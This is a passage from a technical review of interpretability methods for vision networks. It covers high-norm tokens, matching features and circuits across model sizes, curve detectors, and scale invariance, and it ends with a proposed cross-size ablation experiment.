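Token positions match across model sizes, but the same patch of plain road may have an ordinary token in DINOv2-Base and a high-norm token in DINOv2-giant. Zeroing that token would then remove a little information about the road in DINOv2-Base but disrupt attention across the whole image in DINOv2-giant. The following checks take little compute.

1. Run a few hundred images through both networks and plot the norms of the patch tokens after every layer. The output alone is not enough, as DINOv2-L shows.
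2. Report whether each network has a separate high-norm group, what share of tokens it contains, and at which layer it appears.
3. Check the positions to be patched in both the source and the target image. High-norm tokens occur at different positions in different images, so a patch can add one or remove one by accident.
4. Compute means separately for high-norm and ordinary tokens. If one coordinate is 400 in 2% of tokens and near 0 in the rest, its overall mean is 8. Replacing 400 with 8 is almost the same as setting it to zero, whereas Sun and colleagues used the mean of the massive activations themselves.
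5. Repeat the intervention with the high-norm tokens left untouched. If the difference between the small and the large network disappears, those tokens were probably responsible for it.
6. Before attributing a difference to size, test a network of the same size with another training recipe. OpenCLIP-B would have been enough to show that high-norm tokens do not require a large model.

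## Looking for the same features and circuits in the larger network

Blocks and tokens are fairly easy to match between two networks by position or by a property such as norm. Specific features, such as a wheel detector, are harder to match. The counterpart of one ResNet-18 unit could be any of the thousands of units in ResNet-152, or a direction that combines many of them. Researchers have found counterparts for many features, mostly by comparing what activates them, but far fewer have tested whether two networks use matching features in the same way.

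### Finding the counterpart of a known feature

The most common method is to show both networks the same images and look for units whose activations rise and fall together. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied it to eight vision networks, five that recognise images and three that generate them. For each pair of networks, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the same images through both networks and save every unit's map of activations.
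2. Resize the maps to one grid, so that the positions correspond.
3. For every unit u in one network and v in the other, compute the correlation over all N combinations of image and position:

r(u, v) = (1/N) × Σ ((uᵢ − μᵤ)/σᵤ) × ((vᵢ − μᵥ)/σᵥ)

4. Keep the pair only if each unit is among the K best matches of the other.

Here μ and σ are a unit's mean and standard deviation. With K = 5 and 1,600 generated images, this typically produced about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects.

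Two units with highly correlated activations can still differ in a way that matters for an intervention. Suppose 200 of 10,000 image patches show a wheel, 180 on cars and 20 on bicycles. A unit in the small network is on for all 200, while a unit in the large network is on only for the 180 car wheels. Their correlation is about 0.95, so they would probably be each other's best match. Setting the small network's unit to zero could lower accuracy on bicycles, but setting the large network's unit to zero could not, because it is already off on every bicycle.

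Even two units with identical activations may affect the output differently. If both detect wheels, later layers in one network may give wheels a large weight for "sports car", while those in the other rely on the car's outline and hardly use wheels. Correlation between the units depends only on their activations, not on the weights that later layers apply to them.

The matching rule can also miss units. If eight units in the large network detect wheels and K is 1, at most one of them can pair with the small network's wheel unit, and an experimenter who ablates that one leaves the other seven in place. *Rosetta Neurons* dealt with duplicates by also matching the image generator with itself and grouping the units that paired up. The rule also sets no minimum correlation. The most correlated pair always passes, even if its correlation is weak, so a match is weak evidence without a control.

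Synthetic images can separate features that usually occur together in photographs. To study wheels, an experimenter might draw plain discs, rings and spoked wheels at many sizes and plot each unit's response, knowing exactly what changed between drawings. This method works well for features with a few adjustable properties, such as angle and size, but badly for features like dog fur. Drawings are also unusual inputs, and simple drawn curves can push one of InceptionV1's curve units to 24 standard deviations above its average activation. A unit that passes every test with drawings may still respond to something the experimenter didn't draw.

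If the feature is a direction across many units, the experimenter first needs candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder supplies them by approximating each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Only a few features are active at once. Two networks with separate autoencoders still have two lists of features to match. As Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, describe it, Thasarathan and colleagues avoided this step by training one autoencoder jointly on a small set of pretrained networks. An experimenter could then remove a shared feature from each network by removing its direction there. Joint training may blur small differences between the networks, though, and a good reconstruction of the activations does not show that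 later layers use the feature.

Comparing whole layers can also help if it produces an explicit map from one network to the other. *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) ran smaller pretrained networks on each image at several scales and found that a linear transform of the combined features approximates the features of larger models well. An experimenter could use such a map to carry a wheel direction from the small network to the large one. But the map used features from several views of each image, so the result does not show that the small network's activations on a single view would be enough. A close overall fit also depends mostly on the directions that vary most. If wheels account for 0.1% of the variation in a layer, a map that explains 95% of the variation could miss them entirely.

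### Shared units in networks of up to five billion parameters

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted matching units in much larger networks than earlier studies had. Their vision models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 600,000 MLP neurons. They generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model, passed them through an image-recognition network of about the same size (from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 or Pixio family), and kept only the pairs of neurons that were each other's best match.

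The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of neurons x:

R = c × x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

This means that a network with 600,000 neurons has roughly four to seven times as many neurons with counterparts elsewhere as a network with 40,000. Because the larger network has 15 times as many neurons in total, the share with counterparts falls to between 26% and 44% of what it was in the smaller one.

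In control tests, untrained networks had few matches and no trend with size, so a larger pool of candidates does not explain the growth in matches among trained networks. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when Dravid and colleagues mismatched the inputs.

They explain the trend by competition between features for neurons, since a network has more features to represent than neurons. They assume that the importance of the r-th feature falls as r^−β, with β above 1. Each of the most important features gets a neuron nearly to itself, and such neurons recur in other networks. The remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that differ between networks. If they are right, matched neurons should respond more selectively as networks grow while the others remain mixed, and Dravid and colleagues report this pattern in both vision and language models. This may also help explain why Zimmermann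 and colleagues found no general improvement in the units of larger networks, since a shrinking share of clearer units would hardly raise the average.

This is a reason for someone starting from a small network to prefer units that respond to one thing, since a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is less likely to have a counterpart. But each comparison in the study paired two networks of about the same size, so the counts do not measure how many units of a small DINOv2 recur in a large one. The counts are also based only on activations.

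### Curve detectors

Curve detectors have the longest research record of any visual feature. The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 has ten well-studied units that each respond to curves at a preferred angle. Each responds across a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness have little effect. Together, their preferred angles cover the circle except for a few gaps.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve units from lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a small network by hand, and its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones do. Few claims about a vision circuit have such strong support, but this one concerns only InceptionV1.

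Olah and colleagues reported similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks differ greatly in depth, and only the last has a residual stream, so the feature does not seem to depend on one design. This evidence does not meet their standard for a shared circuit, which also requires the same weights between the matching features.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 and tested their features with drawn curves. Some features closely matched known units, and others detected curves at angles that no unit covered. One "double curve" unit, which responds to curves at two very different angles, split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. The double-curve feature weakened as Gorton increased the pressure for sparsity, which suggests that it was partly a product of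 the method. Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and offers examples instead of a systematic test.

A researcher who compared only units could therefore wrongly conclude that a larger network had gained a 40° curve detector, when the smaller one had the same feature spread over several units. Gorton also found that a widely used PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, and that this changed its behaviour significantly. Comparing a few activations with published values would catch such a problem before the researcher starts matching features between networks.

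Curve detectors also appear in transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP, and had people label 6,600 of the resulting features. The second layer of the supervised transformer contained curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together span all angles. Vision transformers drop most of the convolution, so this is a demanding test of whether curve detectors exist in other kinds of network. As with Gorton's detectors, the evidence is how they respond to curves.

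Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that InceptionV1 represents the angle of a curve as a position on one continuous closed loop in activation space. In their view, each unit and each autoencoder feature responds to one stretch of the loop, so neither is the right thing to count.

To test this, they trained an autoencoder whose features are groups of directions. One group with 16 dimensions responded to curves at every angle. As they turned a drawn curve through angles θ, the group's contribution m to the activation traced a loop, which they broke down into waves:

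m(θ) = m₀ + Σ [a_k cos(kθ) + b_k sin(kθ)], for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀, a_k and b_k are fixed vectors. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The first distinguishes a curve from the same curve turned by 180°, while the second takes the same value for both. Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why the responses of some curve-related units in InceptionV1 repeat every 180°.

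If they are right, the number of curve detectors in a network means little. Suppose one network has detectors at 0°, 40° and 80° and another at 20°, 60° and 100°. Matching units by correlation would give every unit a mediocre score, even though both networks represent the same range of angles. Ablating the 40° unit would also test very little, since its neighbours respond to most of the same curves. The counterpart of a curve detector would be the whole loop, so the experimenter should remove or patch all of it.

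It is unclear whether the network itself uses the loop as a single feature. An autoencoder that looks for groups of directions will tend to describe activations in groups, whereas the next layer of InceptionV1 receives the outputs of separate units and can give each its own weight. An experimenter could test this by replacing the group's contribution for a 0° curve with its contribution for a 90° curve and checking whether later layers respond as they do when the image itself contains a 90° curve. Fel and colleagues steered an image generator along such loops and surfaces, but their evidence about InceptionV1's curves comes from observing activations rather than changing them.

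The sequence is better evidence that many networks have curve features than it is for any claim about the number, wiring or importance of those features. Curves are also simple and useful for almost any picture, so curve features are a poor guide to how often wheel or dog features will recur across networks.

### Scale invariance in ResNet-18

A network should recognise a car whether the car fills the picture or is far away. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found sets of units that detect the same pattern at different sizes, and some of the connections that combine these into units that respond to the pattern even when its size changes. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so these findings leave open how a residual network recognises objects at different sizes.

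Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, noticed that the addition at the end of a block could combine responses to different sizes of the same pattern. In some channels, the block's input responds to a small version and the block's own output responds to a larger one, so their sum responds to both. Other channels mostly keep the input or mostly replace it.

The follow-up paper, Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, tested for this with images optimised to activate each part. Let X₁ be the image that most activates a channel at the block's input, and X₂ the one that most activates the same channel in the block's output before the addition. A channel counted as scale-invariant if it met both of these conditions:

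- enlarging X₁ raises the block's own output above its response to the original X₁ (or above zero, if that response is negative);
- after the addition, the response to X₁ is between 2/3 and 3/2 of the response to X₂.

In the last block of the second stage, 23 of 128 channels passed, and in the last block of the third stage 46 of 256 did. Few or none passed elsewhere.

Longon then removed all the passing channels of one block by mean ablation and compared the result with removing equally many random channels, over ten random draws. He measured ImageNet accuracy on the original images and on images enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height. If the passing channels help with changes of size, removing them should do extra harm on the enlarged images. The measure was the ratio

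accuracy without the scale-invariant channels / accuracy without the random channels

Suppose this ratio is 60/60 = 1 on the original images and 38/40 = 0.95 on enlarged ones. The drop from 1 to 0.95 would be the extra harm. Longon found such a drop at every enlargement in both blocks, but the effects were small and he calls the findings tentative.

Longon kept only random sets of channels that did more damage on the original images than the passing channels did, or nearly as much in the third-stage block. This is a sensible way to keep the passing channels from looking special merely because they matter more in general, but it could produce part of the result. Sets chosen for unusually high damage on one kind of image will tend to do less extreme damage on another, which lowers the ratio on enlarged images even if scale invariance has nothing to do with it. An experimenter could check this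 by putting a random set through the whole procedure in place of the scale-invariant one.

The comparison with InceptionV1 supports the idea that networks learn the same pattern at several sizes. InceptionV1 must combine the different sizes by another mechanism, though, because it has no residual addition. The larger ResNets are a natural next test, which Longon leaves for future work. Because ResNet-152 has so many more blocks in its third stage, it could add the small and large versions of a pattern many blocks apart. A search that examined one block at a time might then find nothing, even if the stage as a whole combined the two versions.

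### What 162 vision networks have in common

Mahner and colleagues asked how much a large and varied collection of networks share. For each of 162 networks, they did the following:

1. Run 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and save the activations of the penultimate layer.
2. Fill a table S with the similarity of each pair of photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Approximate the table as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column, or dimension, lists how strongly every photograph shows some property, such as being food.
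4. Pair the 50 dimensions one to one with those of another network, choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement. Score each pair by its squared cosine similarity.
5. Average each dimension's scores over the other 161 networks, after correcting for the agreement that would arise by chance.

A universality score near 1 would mean that a dimension recurs almost perfectly in every other network. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network reach only about 0.84, so the best dimensions achieved 64% of what the method allows. People looking at the top photographs could not make sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind.

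A network's average score had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Among 64 networks trained on ImageNet, the type of architecture made no significant difference to the score. There was also no significant difference between six networks trained on ordinary ImageNet and six trained on a much larger version of it.

These results do not rule out effects of training, because several of the comparisons are small. Ten self-supervised ResNet-50s differed considerably by training objective, but the differences were not significant after correction for the number of tests. In another set of ResNet-50s, all trained on the same images, the task made a clear difference, and classifying objects and scenes led to the most universal dimensions. Among four networks that differed only in training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while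 those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some choices could still have an effect within a family. Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt view would also predict the result for faces.

An average score could stay level from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 even if the larger network had lost some shared dimensions and gained others. Finding out whether a particular dimension survives would require matching the two networks directly. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 networks, so others can make such comparisons without running any network.

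Mahner and colleagues' most relevant finding for transfer is that a dimension's importance to the similarity table was almost unrelated to its universality. They left each dimension out of the approximation in turn and measured how much worse the approximation fitted the table. The correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 over all dimensions. A researcher who studied only the shared dimensions of a small network would therefore miss much of what determines which images it treats as alike.

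Shared and unshared dimensions may still differ in how much they matter to a network's answers. Leaving a dimension's column out of a table does not ablate it, because the network still runs with that dimension. In an odd-one-out task, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. An intervention on class scores might also show a difference between the two halves.

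### Circuits in vision transformers

*Seeing Through Circuits* looks for circuits at the level of connections. It treats a vision transformer as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs send signals to later parts through the residual stream. For one ImageNet class, the method runs as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. For each one, take a copy with the object erased and the gap filled in to match the background.
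2. Replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the copy.
3. If the score of the correct class relative to the others barely changes, leave that connection out of the circuit. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for the other connections.

In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy on their class. Related classes had more similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with those for objects, and the revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles.

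The second network was an OpenCLIP model of similar size. The paper extracted circuits from it for 13 misleading words written on photographs, then suppressed the signals associated with the attack along those circuits. With large writing, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. With writing in a border around the image, the defence also worked but lowered accuracy by seven points. This is strong evidence that these circuits carry the misleading text in OpenCLIP, but the paper did not match circuits between its two networks.

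*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features instead. It set every feature to its median activation, restored only those in the circuit, and measured the circuit's faithfulness as the normalised recovery of the class score. The table averages over circuits of different sizes. Its last two columns give the share of the score lost when the circuit is removed.

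| Network | Faithfulness, found circuits (%) | Faithfulness, random circuits (%) | Loss without found circuits (%) | Loss without random circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1 | 30.2 | 99.6 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 | 85.1 | 27.5 | 99.8 | 90.1 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 27.0 | 99.7 | 84.4 |

The method works on three networks, each trained with a different recipe. Faithfulness is more convincing than the drop in score from removing the circuit's features, because removing random features also eliminated most of the score. Each network has its own features and circuit, so the results do not show that the three use corresponding circuits.

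### Do the circuits depend on the images?

Before comparing circuits from two networks, a researcher needs to know how much circuits vary within one network. *Seeing Through Circuits* extracted circuits for the same class from different samples of images. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would therefore share 75 to 89. The paper interprets the rest as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. If circuits from two networks had a similarity of 0.7, the difference could come entirely from the choice of images.

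Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe a way to find the stable part. They repeatedly delete a random selection of the images, run any circuit-finding method on the remainder, and count how often each component appears. Components that appear in nearly all runs belong to the certified circuit, those that almost never appear are outside it, and the method makes no decision about the others. The certificate covers up to r added, removed or replaced images, with

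r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where p is the probability of deleting each image, τ is the required share of runs, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5. An edit can affect a run only if at least one edited image survives the deletion. With five edits, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A component that appeared in more than 95% of the runs would still appear in more than half of them.

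Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a Base-size vision transformer and a language model. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images, such as objects in unfamiliar settings, and used fewer components. For African crocodiles, the method kept units that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds, presumably because birds appeared in some of the photographs.

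The guarantee covers changes to the images, not to the network. It is still useful for transfer, because a component that disappears when five photographs change is a poor candidate to look for in a larger model. Certifying the circuits in both networks before comparing them would remove much of the variation unrelated to size.

### The missing test

| Study | What it compared between networks | Where it intervened |
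|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Neurons* | Correlated activations | On the inputs of image generators |
| Dravid and colleagues | Correlated activations | Not in counting shared units |
| Mahner and colleagues | Which photographs each network groups together | Nowhere |
| Gorton | Nothing; studied InceptionV1 alone | Nowhere |
| Longon | Patterns at several sizes, as in InceptionV1 | ResNet-18 |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Types of feature, including curve detectors | Three networks, each on its own circuits |
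| *Seeing Through Circuits* | How well one method works | Two networks, each on its own circuits |
| Anani and colleagues | How well one method works | Several networks, each on its own circuits |

None of these studies matched a feature in two classifiers and changed it in both to compare the effects. Two studies from earlier sections come closer. Jiang and colleagues used one procedure to find the neurons behind high-norm tokens in several transformers, and moved the high norms in each. Zhou and colleagues predicted which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, but only across AlexNets of the same size trained on the same data.

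For the wheel unit, a full test would combine the two approaches. It needs two networks with one training recipe, such as the first torchvision releases of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and could run as follows:

1. In the small network, ablate the wheel unit and record the change in the score of the correct class, separately for each of the 1,000 classes. Subtract the change from a control of the same size.
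2. Find the counterpart in the large network by correlation on one set of photographs. Confirm it on other photographs and on drawings that separate wheels from plates, rings and whole cars. Include duplicates, so that the counterpart may be a group of units or a direction.
3. Before any ablation in the large network, write down the prediction. It might be that the same ten classes lose most, in roughly the same order, and that the total loss is at least half as large.
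4. Ablate the counterpart and its controls in the large network, using images that played no part in the matching.
5. Compare the predicted and actual changes over all classes, for example by rank correlation.

The result should be compared with two baselines. A second small network, trained from a different random seed, gives a realistic upper limit, since a prediction is unlikely to work better across sizes than between two networks of the same design. A randomly chosen unit from the same layer gives a lower limit.

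A stricter comparison is with a guess that uses no information from the small network's ablation. One can guess from ResNet-152 alone that removing a unit will hurt performance on the classes that activate it most. If this guess is as accurate as the prediction from ResNet-50, the ablation in ResNet-50 added nothing, even though that prediction was correct.

Researchers can also check whether the match is specific by ablating a few other units that correlate with the wheel unit almost as well as the chosen counterpart does. The match is not specific if removing these units does the same damage to the same classes. If only removing the counterpart has the predicted effect, the counterpart has the same role as the wheel unit.

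The same design can test circuits. If curve units feed the wheel unit in the small network, ablating their counterparts in the large one should weaken its wheel response, and ablating texture units with equal activations should weaken it less. Measuring the wheel response has an advantage over measuring accuracy, because later layers can compensate for the ablation and mask its effect on accuracy.
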